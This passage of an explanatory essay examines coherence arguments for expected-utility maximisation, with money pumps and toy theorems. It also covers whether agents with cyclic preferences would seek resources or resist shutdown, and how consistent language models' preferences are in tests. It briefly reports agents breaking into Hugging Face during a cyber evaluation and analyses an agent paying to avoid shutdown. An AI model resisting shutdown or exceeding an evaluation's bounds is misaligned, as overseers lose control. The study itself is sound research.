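4. So advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, or at least act as if they did.

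Only the first of these is a theorem. The second rests on money-pump arguments, which need assumptions about how the agent chooses, and the third is a forecast about engineering and economics. Many writers add that utility maximisers will tend to seek resources and resist being shut down. This is why the argument matters to people who worry about AI.

### Is there a coherence theorem?

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) starts with someone whose preferences form a cycle. They prefer onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. After three swaps, each to a topping they prefer, they have the mushroom pizza they started with and one penny less. Any of the six strict rankings of the toppings would have prevented this, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that one ranking is more logical than the others.

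Some of his other examples don't need an exploitative trader. A hospital might pay $1 million for a transplant that saves one life but refuse to spend $10,000 on hygiene training that would save a hundred. It could save more lives with the same money. To save as many lives as possible, it has to act as if it put a consistent price on a life. But we can only call its spending wasteful because we already know what it is trying to achieve.

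In a footnote, Yudkowsky concedes that the essay contains no real coherence theorem, only intuitive arguments that one ought to exist. For a real one, he points to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, the website for which he wrote the essay, is similarly cautious about cycles: "we might be able to prove some kind of theorem" that links them to dominated strategies.

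Elliott Thornley, whose policy for agents with preferential gaps we described in the last section, reviewed the theorems that people cite and found none showing that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Does it link inconsistent preferences to dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker-Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms maximise expected utility | No |
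| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions work like probabilities | No |
| Dutch book | Beliefs that break the rules of probability can lead to a sure loss | No, only inconsistent beliefs |
| Wald's complete class | An undominated policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities | Only if preferences are already complete and transitive |

An agent with a cycle fails the condition in the last row, so Wald's theorem doesn't apply to it.

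The AI researcher Rohin Shah answered Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose that for any two situations, an agent has an amount it would pay to move from one to the other (or would have to receive, if the amount is negative). If no round trip costs it money overall, then an agent that would pay to move from x to y, and from y to z, would have to be paid to move from z to x. The 2–2–1 agent violates this, since it would pay for every move around its cycle.

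Thornley replied that this rules out cycles of strict preference, which is much weaker than requiring expected utility maximization. He and Shah agree about the mathematics and disagree mainly about what should be called a "coherence theorem". For cycles, though, Shah's result is enough. Thornley's objection is strongest against the claim that agents must fill their preferential gaps, whereas cycles are the violation for which something close to a theorem exists. The argument against cycles still assumes that the agent will actually pay for each move it prefers, and a resolute agent, which keeps to a plan, may refuse.

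### A theorem without traders

John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a different result in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). Their model has no chance events, so the agent's action at each moment determines the world's next state. The agent's preferences can depend only on the state at some final time.

Their simplest example is a policy of always staying put in a world where every state can be reached from every other. If that policy is optimal, each state must be at least as good as all the others, because otherwise the agent would do better by leaving. All final states must therefore have the same value, so nothing the agent does matters.

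We can put the running cycle into this setting. Let the final states be a, b and c. One step before the end, the agent is in one of three places. From the first it can reach a or b, from the second b or c, and from the third c or a. It picks a, b and c respectively. If these choices are optimal for some values V, then

V(a) ≥ V(b) ≥ V(c) ≥ V(a),

so all three values are equal. The cyclic agent is optimal only if its choices make no difference.

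In general, Wentworth and Lorell look for pairs of final states where the policy picks different states from different starting points, although both were available each time. For the policy to be optimal, the two states must have equal value. If these equalities link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for uniform values. They prove that such policies exist and are exactly the ones with inconsistencies of this kind. Our three choices contain no inconsistent pair, because each pair comes up only once, but they count any cycle as a further inconsistency in the last step of the proof.

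This theorem shows that an agent can't behave like this if it optimises the final state and isn't indifferent between all final states. It doesn't rely on money or on anyone exploiting the agent, but it also doesn't show that the agent loses anything by its own standards. Somebody still has to argue that advanced AI systems will optimise the final state.

The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than expected utility. There are no chance events and therefore no lotteries, so the values only have to put the final states in the right order. Wentworth and Lorell expect that they could add a little randomness in how states change, but note that the proof fails under uncertainty about the *current* state.

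The result also holds approximately. Suppose each choice in our cycle loses at most ε, measured by some values V. Then b can be at most ε better than a, c at most ε better than b, and a at most ε better than c, so no two of the three differ by more than 2ε. An agent can therefore have a cycle among outcomes of nearly equal value and still be nearly optimal. This makes it harder to argue that training will remove every cycle.

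### Would an agent with a cycle still seek resources?

If an AI system has cyclic preferences, no utility function can represent them. Predictions that rely on one then need another basis, though some of them still hold.

The usual reason to expect an agent to seek resources is that resources help with almost any goal. Let d be the outcome in which the agent gets none of a, b or c, and suppose the 2–2–1 agent prefers each of these to d with strength k. Suppose also that it is certain to get what it aims for if it has extra resources, and otherwise has an even chance of getting that or d.

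For an SSB agent with a fixed aim x, resources are always worth having, because φ(x, ½x + ½d) = k/2. The harder test is whether the cycle can make the agent give up resources in order to change its aim. The worst case compares b with resources to a without them:

φ(b, ½a + ½d) = ½ × (−2) + ½ × k = (k − 2)/2.

If k is above 2, the agent prefers b with resources to a without them, even though it prefers a to b. It then prefers every plan with resources to every plan without them, and the cycle affects only what it does with the resources.

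If k is only 1, the cycle makes a difference, because the agent now prefers an even chance of a or d to b for certain. The smallest dominating group then includes a plan without resources. An agent that picks anything from that group might choose that plan, but an agent that uses its maximal lottery p\* would not. Since φ(p\*, q) is 0 for any lottery q over a, b and c, and φ(p\*, d) is k, p\* with resources beats every plan without them for any positive k.

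The result is similar for the majority-vote agent. Its three utility functions assign 0, 1 and 2 to the outcomes in its cycle, in different orders. If all three assign −3 to d, even a certain outcome with utility 0 is better than an even chance of 2 or −3, which has an expected utility of −0.5. All three functions therefore rank having resources higher, whichever outcomes we compare. A cycle can only arise where the functions rank options differently, so it can't affect a prediction that holds under all three. The same reasoning applies to resisting shutdown, if the agent ranks being shut down well below everything in its cycle.

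Shutdown could instead be part of the cycle. Let c be the state of being shut down. While the agent is doing b, it would pay up to $2 to stay on, but while it is doing a, it would pay up to $1 to be switched off. It also prefers a to b, so an operator could offer it a in exchange for b and then shut it down. The agent would prefer b to being shut down, but by then it can't act. This only works on a short-sighted agent. An agent that foresaw the shutdown would compare it with b at the start and refuse to switch.

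The prediction that an agent will keep its options open is less reliable. A consistent agent never pays to have fewer options, unless having them costs something or affects how others behave. But in the three-offer money pump, a foresighted agent with cyclic preferences pays a cent to stop the offers.

Shah similarly argues that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has almost no content in a deterministic world where an AI system can predict everything, because without lotteries it amounts to little more than a consistent ranking. If you think a powerful AI system could be just as dangerous in that world, the theorem can't explain the danger. The calculations above support this. The agent seeks resources because it cares about outcomes that resources help it reach, and it can care about those outcomes even with a cycle in its preferences.

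### Is there a pressure towards coherence?

Katja Grace defends a weaker claim than the original argument in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). She thinks there is some pressure on agents to become coherent, but "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant". For an agent to reform itself, it would have to

- detect the inconsistency, which may be difficult if it involves many preferences at once;
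- face a realistic loss that is large enough to be worth the trouble;
- treat that loss as a reason to change; and
- be able to change its own preferences.

An outside party with power over the agent, such as its developer, could also supply the pressure toward coherence. Training can remove an inconsistency without the agent noticing it, but only if the inconsistency lowers the agent's score. By the approximate version of the toy theorem, a cycle among outcomes that the training process scores almost equally barely lowers the agent's score. We should therefore expect training to remove cycles among outcomes it rewards differently and to leave many others in place.

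Grace has raised a more basic doubt about whether an incoherent agent has any reason, by its own standards, to reform. The pizza buyer lost a penny but approved of every swap. Why should the buyer see the lost penny as evidence of a mistake, rather than see the three improvements as evidence that the penny was well spent?

The problem spreads to other options if we treat every chain of preferences as a preference. The 2–2–1 agent pays almost $15 over three laps, and each step is an improvement by its own preferences. Suppose it values another option, d, at $10 less than a. It then prefers d to a minus almost $15, so the chain makes d better than a, even though the agent also prefers a to d directly. With enough laps, the same happens to anything it would trade for money. Grace suggests that such an agent might end up effectively indifferent between everything, and could justify becoming less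 coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

The weak point is the assumption about chains. The 2–2–1 agent can compare a directly with a minus $15, and it prefers a. We could conclude that it prefers a minus $15 only by applying transitivity, which this agent violates. So its own preferences give it a reason not to go round the loop, but that reason doesn't count against any one of its three preferences. The agent could avoid the loop by planning to stop after one swap, and its preferences would still be cyclic.

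The philosopher Adam Bales points out that reform can also look bad to the agent that carries it out. Suppose the 2–2–1 agent builds a successor with HodgeRank's scores of 1/3, 0 and −1/3. The successor will pay up to 67 cents to swap c for a. The original agent prefers c to a with strength 1, so it counts each such swap as a loss of up to $1.67. A full lap of the money pump costs it up to $5. At those prices, the original agent should find the successor worthwhile only if the new preferences prevent at least one lap for every three of these swaps.

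Bales doubts more generally that advanced AI will avoid every possible exploitation. An agent gains nothing from immunity to a money pump that nobody will ever run, and consistent preferences don't protect it against fraud, threats or a trader who knows more about the market. The effort spent making it consistent could instead go into making it better at finance. Maximising expected utility over finely described states of the world is also computationally intractable. He mentions that company boards survive in ruthless markets even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. This example is suggestive at best, since nobody knows how much such cycles cost companies, and market competition selects much less precisely than training on millions of graded attempts. Bales himself gives the example little weight. He expects pressure towards *approximate* coherence, mostly in situations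 that an AI system meets often or where somebody is likely to exploit it.

Even if the pressure towards coherence is real and strong, it doesn't determine which utility function the agent ends up with. Grace expects reformed agents to resemble their earlier selves, only less conflicted. Her example is an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. It will probably settle on a rate like twelve, and won't develop an unrelated desire. She also expects it to become more effective, as a company would if it stopped rotating between three chief executives with different plans.

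This is convincing for the red balls, where every nearby repair leads to much the same behaviour. For a cycle, the nearby repairs are very different, because reversing any one of its three preferences gives a ranking with a different option at the top. If a, b and c are three things an AI system might do with the world, the pressure towards coherence doesn't determine which one the system will end up ranking first. The strengths of its preferences could decide this, or its history could, as it does for the agent that stops at b because it won't buy back what it has sold. niplav suggests that agents may begin as collections of simpler agents that bargain with one another, in which case the result also depends on which of them bargains best.

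### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) challenges our assumption so far that it would mean something for an AI system to maximise expected utility. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, we can give a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to every other history. Any agent then maximises utility, even a robot that only twitches.

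The running cycle disappears in the same way. Suppose the agent starts with a and pays one cent each time to swap to c, then b, then a. We can explain this with a utility for holding each item at each time:

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Holding b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Holding c | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each cent paid lowers the agent's total utility by 0.01, and the trader leaves after a refusal, as before. Refusing the first swap yields a total of 1, stopping after one swap yields 0.99, and stopping after two yields 1.98. Making all three swaps yields 2.97, the highest total, so a consistent agent with these utilities does what the cyclic agent does. It wanted to have c for a while and then b for a while, and the three cents bought that, so they weren't wasted.

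The redescription treats c at time 1 and c at time 2 as different outcomes. No option comes up twice, so no chain of preferences can return to its start. But for the same reason, nothing we learn about one choice applies to the next. If the trader offers c again at time 4, we can add a column that favours c or a column that favours a, and both fit everything the agent has done. After ten more offers there are 1,024 possible patterns of acceptance and refusal, and each maximises some utility function of this kind. In the terms we used for learning preferences, the theory shatters every questionnaire. The cyclic relation is more informative here because, together with the rule that the agent accepts any preferred swap, it predicts a single pattern.

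Shah thinks people are likely to build AI systems that pursue goals, but that this claim needs its own argument. He didn't conclude that AI is safe. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to his post, agrees that his reasoning is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

### Restricting what counts as an outcome

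Most replies to Shah limit what a utility function may depend on. Wentworth and Lorell allow only the final state, because they see coherence as a property of agents that try to influence things far away in time. If only time 3 counts in our example, the agent ends up with a and three cents less, when it could have kept a for free, so its strategy is dominated again. They compare this restriction to the one on electric fields, which can take any shape if charges can be anywhere, but must obey strict laws in empty space. *Coherence of caches and agents* likewise gets a less arbitrary value function by considering only long-term utility.

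This restores the argument's content but narrows its scope. Some sensible behaviour looks cyclic if we count only where someone ends up. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly out and paid again to come home, when the passenger wanted the trip. Grace concludes that behaviour alone can't prove anyone incoherent, but she doesn't think this makes the charge empty. If the passenger cared only about being in the best place at the end, the two flights would be a waste, even though some other utility function would justify them.

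Another option is to allow utilities over whole histories but require them to be simple. Bales considers this, on the grounds that simple functions may be easier to compute. It would exclude a table with a new, arbitrary column for every moment, but not a utility function that rewards getting c, b and a in rotation, which we can write in one line and which fits the running cycle as long as the offers arrive on time. To distinguish an agent with this rotating utility function from a cyclic one, the trader could skip the offer at time 4 and offer c at time 5, when the rotating agent wants b. The cyclic agent would still buy c, while the rotating agent would keep its cent. So a restriction to simple functions gives us something to test, but it doesn't guarantee that the consistent description will fit the agent better than the cyclic one.

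Defenders of the coherence argument also argue that training would remove any preference for circular histories before it became established, because reinforcement learning rewards an AI system for results and a system that went in circles would score badly. One defender cites the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation, and argues that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too disorganised to do this.

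This is a good reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes, at least when developers train them on tasks with a checkable result. But the reason comes from how people train AI, not from the coherence theorems. The attack also doesn't show that the agents had a single utility function. An agent that prefers breaking in over every alternative can carry out a long plan to do so and still have cyclic preferences among the things it might do next.

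## How inconsistent are the preferences of current AI systems, and how are they modelled?

Most tests of AI preferences use large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, because researchers can ask them to choose between any two options that words can describe. Their choices often contradict each other. A contradiction can come from a cyclic preference, from chance, from the order of the options, or from a role that the question suggests, and each of these needs a different mathematical model.

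### Tests of the four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms on several families of language models:

- Completeness. The model chooses between, for example, $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and then sees the same options in reverse order. It passes if it picks the same option both times.
- Transitivity. The model compares three options in pairs, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result. It fails if its choices form a cycle.
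- Continuity. The model chooses between $20 for certain and a lottery that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, it should switch only once.
- Independence. The model compares $30 with $20, then compares a 67% chance of each, with $10 otherwise. It passes if its preference stays the same.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer ("thinking" models) passed more often than models that answer at once, across model families and sizes. With thinking on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from choosing a sure sum to choosing a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff rose above the sure sum. Without thinking, models often gambled at about the same rate whatever the payoffs were.

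These scores are a useful general measure of consistency, but they don't correspond neatly to the axioms. A model that always picks the first option fails the completeness test, although it has no preferential gap like that of Aumann's cocoa drinker. The continuity test can't detect a violation of continuity, because such conditions have no content for a finite collection of options, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. A model that switches back and forth violates the other axioms instead. In the independence example, the first lottery is at least as good as the second whatever happens, so an agent that makes the Allais choices would pass.

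For the continuity and independence tests, Tak and colleagues also told the models to maximise their monetary gain. A model that passes these tests has shown that it can pursue a goal it was given, which is different from having consistent preferences of its own. Even without such an instruction, it can be unclear what a model's answer expresses. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose between $20 and $30, it concluded in its written reasoning that it should answer "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, but then chose the $30.

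Larger models may be more consistent. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of described events. They reported that preference cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and fell below 1% in the largest. Andrews considers the finding contested, because later stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found that substantial incoherence remained.

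Bini, Cong and colleagues found a different pattern when they gave models questions from research on human biases. More advanced models often answered questions about beliefs rationally, but their answers to questions about preferences were more human-like. Since many people make the Allais choices, a model can become less like an expected-utility maximiser as it becomes more like a person. Telling the models to decide rationally reduced the biases.

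Inconsistent answers can also make a model exploitable. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) constructed money pumps from models' intransitive orderings, and Dutch books from their incoherent probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. They also proposed correcting the models' outputs afterwards.

### Do language models rank moral wrongs?

The most detailed test of transitivity concerns moral judgements. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for other people's physical well-being. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets in all.

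The models answered "1" or "2". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or number) before it produces one, so Wasson and colleagues could read the probability of each answer directly, without sampling error. However, they had to switch off the models' reasoning and leave out models such as Claude, for which these probabilities aren't available.

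In 36 of the 60 sets, some ranking of the principles matched the model's more probable answer in all 21 pairs. The model gave every one of those answers a probability of at least 90% in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues also asked whether a model might draw on several rankings, as Regenwetter and colleagues had asked about people. Only 13 sets were compatible with any mixture of rankings.

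They conclude that most of the models lack the structure that moral judgement requires. The models' choices are still far from random. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and there are about 2.1 million ways to choose between the principles in every pair. Only 5,040 of these match a ranking, so a model that chose at random would match one about once in 416 sets of answers. The test is also strict, since a single reversed preference can fail it.

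A more serious problem is that in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping the order of the two situations changed the ranking or the violations. In one set, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven, but after the swap they came second to last. Its two rankings differ on 18 of the 21 pairs, and in each of those 18, Grok chose the situation in the same position both times.

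A model that favours one answer position can appear to have a perfect ranking. Suppose a study always lists fairness before loyalty, and both before authority. A model that always picks the first option will appear to rank the three in that order. So a transitive result is weak evidence of consistent preferences unless it holds when the options are reordered.

### How averaging can create a ranking

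Researchers often deal with such effects by averaging. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four models put physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do. But Gemini's averages passed the mixture test even though all 12 of its separate sets had failed it.

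Averaging over the two orders can make a model pass the test by hiding how strongly it chose. For example, a model might strongly favour whichever option comes first, but choose x over y 73% of the time if position had no effect. It might then choose x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% when x comes second. The average is 55%, much closer to an even split than 73%. Regenwetter and colleagues' condition for a mixture of rankings always holds when all three pairwise probabilities lie between 1/3 and 2/3. With seven options there are further conditions, but probabilities close enough to 50% satisfy those as well.

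Averaging the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), would be better. In the example these are about 4 and −2, with an average of 1, which corresponds to 73%. This recovers the right answer if position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every pair.

Averaging didn't help Llama 4, whose preferences still formed cycles in 11 of the 35 groups of three principles, slightly more than the nine or so that coin flips would produce. Yet *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that older Llama models generally satisfied transitivity in choices between gambles, and that only versions tuned for chat violated it. Results about one kind of choice may not carry over to another.

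### Telling a stable cycle from other inconsistencies

If an AI model gives different answers to the same question, one sample of its choices may contain a cycle by chance. Random utility models describe this variation by assuming that, before each choice, the agent draws a utility for every option from a probability distribution and then picks the option with the highest utility.

Boltzmann rationality is a related model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning. The probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U(c) is the expected utility of c. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it gets closer to always choosing the best option. If β is above 0, the agent picks the better of two options more than half the time, so its majority choices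 can't form a cycle.

A general random utility model can use any mixture of rankings, so it can produce majority cycles, as it did for the student's adviser who taught in different buildings. But these cycles can't be very reliable. For the three preferences in a cycle, the condition for such mixtures becomes

P(a, b) + P(b, c) + P(c, a) ≤ 2.

An agent that chooses in the direction of the cycle 60% of the time has a total of 1.8, which changing rankings could explain. At 90% the total is 2.7, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

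A language model gives every possible token some probability. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes, there is always some chance that its answer names neither option, so a model that samples its answers can't satisfy completeness exactly. In practice this hardly matters for simple questions. In the moral tests, the answers "1" and "2" together received more than 98% of the probability on average in every model.

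Repeating a question reveals how much of an inconsistency is random, but it can't show the effect of wording. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give an example that involves probabilities rather than preferences. They gave 15 models the past returns of a stock and asked for the probability that its next return would fall in various ranges. One model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two combined. Someone who buys bets on the separate ranges and sells a bet on the combined range at these prices makes a profit whatever the stock does.

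With the stakes scaled to total one dollar, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. For GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions, so Andrews and Sarkar attribute little of its incoherence to randomness. Irrelevant remarks mattered much more, and some, such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this", raised the guaranteed profit by as much as ten times. When the researchers asked about all 14 ranges in a single question, nearly all of the model's incoherence disappeared.

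Other tests directly examine the effect of an option's description. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) searches for Dutch books between different descriptions of the same event, which would show that a model assigns probabilities to the descriptions rather than to the event. The same method works for preferences. If a model prefers a to b under one wording and b to a under another, we should resolve that reversal before looking for a cycle among a, b and c.

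Changing the model's role can also change its preferences. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 to act as if it felt even mild fear, it never gambled. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, so the role mostly replaced one set of preferences with another. However, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning a model professional roles, such as "economist", made its purchases substantially less consistent. Pooling answers given in a fearful role and a neutral one could also produce preference cycles that appear in neither role alone.

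The table summarises how we can distinguish these cases.

| Source of inconsistency | What we would observe | Suitable representation |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Answers to one question vary, but majority choices fit a ranking | One utility function with noise |
| Changing rankings | Majority choices may cycle, but the three probabilities add up to at most 2 | General random utility model |
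| Position or wording | Answers change when we swap or reword the options | Utilities plus a term for position or wording |
| Role | Answers are consistent within each role but differ between roles | One utility function for each role |
| Stable cycle | The probabilities add up to more than 2 in every order and wording, within one role | SSB function or coalitions of utilities |

We can choose between the two representations in the last row by testing independence. We add the same chance of c to both a and b, and ask the model to compare them again. An agent with the 2–2–1 SSB function reverses its preference when the chance of c is above 40%, whereas an agent that takes a majority vote among utility functions never does. We can't yet tell from the results of Tak and colleagues or Wasson and colleagues how often we need either representation, because neither group isolates a cycle that persists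 within a fixed role when the questions are repeated, reworded and asked with the options in both orders.

*The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper by Hägele and colleagues, defines "incoherence" differently, as the share of a model's errors that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent bias. They found that errors became more incoherent by this measure as models reasoned for longer. This doesn't contradict the finding that thinking improves compliance with the axioms, because a model could repeat the same preference cycle on every attempt with no variation, or vary a great deal by making random mistakes around a sensible ranking.

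### Fitting the cyclic preferences of raters

Machine learning researchers already have methods for fitting cyclic preferences, which they developed to train language models on human feedback. In this kind of training, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The raters may be people or other AI models. Developers then usually fit a *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each response x a score s(x) and assumes that

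P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(y) − s(x))).

The Bradley-Terry model is Boltzmann rationality for two options, so it can't represent a majority cycle. Suppose raters prefer a to b 70% of the time, b to c 70% of the time, and c to a 60% of the time, which corresponds to the 2–2–1 cycle. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting model predicts 53% for a over b, 53% for b over c, and 57% for a over c. It reverses the preference between a and c and greatly understates the other two. As with HodgeRank, most of the information was in the cycle, which scores can't express.

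AI raters do produce such data. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu and colleagues studied rankings in which a language model judges others by comparing each with a single baseline. They found that the judge's preferences were non-transitive, so the ranking depended on the choice of baseline. To address this, they compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. On one measure, this raised agreement with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. This is a repair in our earlier sense, since the final scores still omit the cycles.

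The *general preference model* of Zhang and colleagues keeps the cycles. It gives each response an *embedding*, a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. With two numbers per response, the score for x over y is

s(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁,

and the formula above then turns this score into a probability. Swapping x and y changes the sign, just as it does in an SSB function. The embeddings a = (1, 0), b = (0, 2) and c = (−1, −1), for example, give scores of 2 for a over b, 2 for b over c, and 1 for c over a, which is exactly the 2–2–1 cycle. If we average the three embeddings using the probabilities of its maximal lottery (2/5, 1/5 and 2/5), the result is (0, 0). That point has a score of 0 against everything, as a maximal lottery should in a cycle of three.

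Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every embedding is (s(x), 1), because the score is then s(x) − s(y). More complicated cycles need longer embeddings, and the score sums the same expression over successive pairs of numbers. Storing eight numbers for each of a thousand responses takes 8,000 numbers, while storing a separate strength for every pair would take 499,500. Unlike a table of pairs, the network can also compute embeddings for responses that no rater has compared.

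Zhang and colleagues report that their model outperformed Bradley-Terry by up to 5.6% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a model picks the better of two responses. Language models trained with it improved by up to 9.3% on later evaluations. On data that they built to be cyclic, Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing. RewardBench consists of separate pairs, each with one correct answer, so the improvement there isn't evidence that real raters have cyclic preferences. It probably has some other cause, such as the model's greater flexibility.

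When a preference model is cyclic, there may be no best response for the developer to train towards. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos and colleagues look instead for an equilibrium, which is a policy (a rule that gives each possible response a probability) whose responses raters prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other policy. For the 70–70–60 raters, this policy gives response a with probability 40%, b with 20% and c with 40%. It is the maximal lottery again, with P(x over y) − ½ as the SSB function. In practice, the training also penalises policies that move too far from the original language model, so the result is only approximately maximal.

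These methods normally describe the raters' preferences, not the model's. A language model that produces a, b and c in those proportions may have been trained on cyclic preferences without having any itself. To find out what it prefers, we would have to ask it to choose between the responses, then run the checks in the table on its choices.

### Turning axiom violations into penalties

Andrews proposes using representation theorems to measure inconsistency and, possibly, to train it away. Such a theorem shows that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some utility function, set of probabilities, or both can explain it. A developer can therefore generate artificial choices, collect the model's answers, and calculate how far they are from satisfying the axioms, without having to decide which answers are right.

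For probabilities, the penalty is the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book per dollar staked, which Andrews and Sarkar measured. For preferences, Andrews uses purchases. If a model buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, it reveals that it likes the first at least as much. By Afriat's theorem, a utility function can explain a set of purchases exactly when no chain of these revealed preferences leads from one basket to another that the model bought when the first cost less.

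The size of a violation depends on how much money the model could have saved. Recall the shopper who spent 22 on each of three baskets, although the next basket in her cycle would have cost only 13. Suppose we count a basket as affordable only if it cost less than some fraction e of her budget. The cycle disappears once e falls to 13/22, or about 0.59. This number is the *critical cost efficiency index*. It is 1 for a consistent shopper, and Andrews's penalty is 1 minus the index, or 0.41 here. (The index can miss a violation when a basket costs exactly the whole budget, but he shows that drawing the prices at random avoids this.)

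By this measure, even old language models did very well. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in experiments by Chen and colleagues on risk, time, social preferences and food. *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen and Liu, 2025) adds that the model's scores were higher than those of human subjects, and were robust to randomness but sensitive to how the questions framed the decision. However, the experiments used only two goods and relatively few budgets. With two goods, purchases can form a longer cycle only if two of them already contradict each other, so this was an easy test for the kind of inconsistency that concerns us.

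Andrews describes a similar penalty for choices under uncertainty. The model divides a budget among assets that each pay out in one possible state of the world. The penalty is zero exactly when a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, with the usual aversion to risk, can explain all the model's choices. He found no published tests of this kind on language models.

He recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, since a cautious pensioner and a venture capitalist needn't have the same preferences. But if the model answers paraphrases of the same question differently, that should count as a violation. His proposal included no training experiments. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) set out to supply them.

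Tak and colleagues found that most of their models strongly preferred a gamble with known 50% odds to one with unknown odds. Andrews observes that some people may want an AI system to be cautious in this way, but a penalty based on expected utility would remove that caution. He suggests weaker axioms, such as those of the max–min model, for developers who want to keep it.

A model with a penalty of zero can still have bad aims. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% has coherent probabilities. A model that always spends half its budget on each of two goods also passes Afriat's test, even if its user wanted only one of them. Andrews therefore treats the penalties as an addition to other training signals, not a substitute. Training against inconsistency alone could make a harmful aim more consistent, since the penalty is the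 same for every utility function.

### Why choices alone can't separate preferences from mistakes

All of these methods start from a model's choices, but a bias can explain a choice as well as a preference can, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. They describe an agent as a reward function, which determines what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and errors. We observe only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour.

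Suppose a language model reliably chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. We could explain this in at least four ways:

- It has cyclic preferences and acts on all of them.
- It ranks the options a, b, c, but a bias makes it choose c over a.
- It ranks them c, b, a, and a bias makes it choose the worse option in two of the three pairs.
- It has no preferences among them and is following a rule for answering questions.

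More data about these choices won't help, because all four explanations predict them equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. If a short program describes an agent that maximises some reward, we can add two minus signs to get an agent that *minimises* the opposite reward. The new program is hardly longer and produces exactly the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this as a difficulty for methods that try to learn people's biases along with their preferences, because we can't use the data to rule out that people are trying to get what they like least.

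An SSB function or a random utility model can still predict an AI system's choices without identifying which of them are mistakes. Repairing the system's preferences, or acting on its behalf, does require identifying the mistakes, and that takes either an assumption from outside the data or evidence about how the system works internally. Researchers who cancel out the effect of position already make one such assumption, that the system has no preference about the order of the options. This is surely reasonable, but a system that preferred whichever option came first would have given the same answers.
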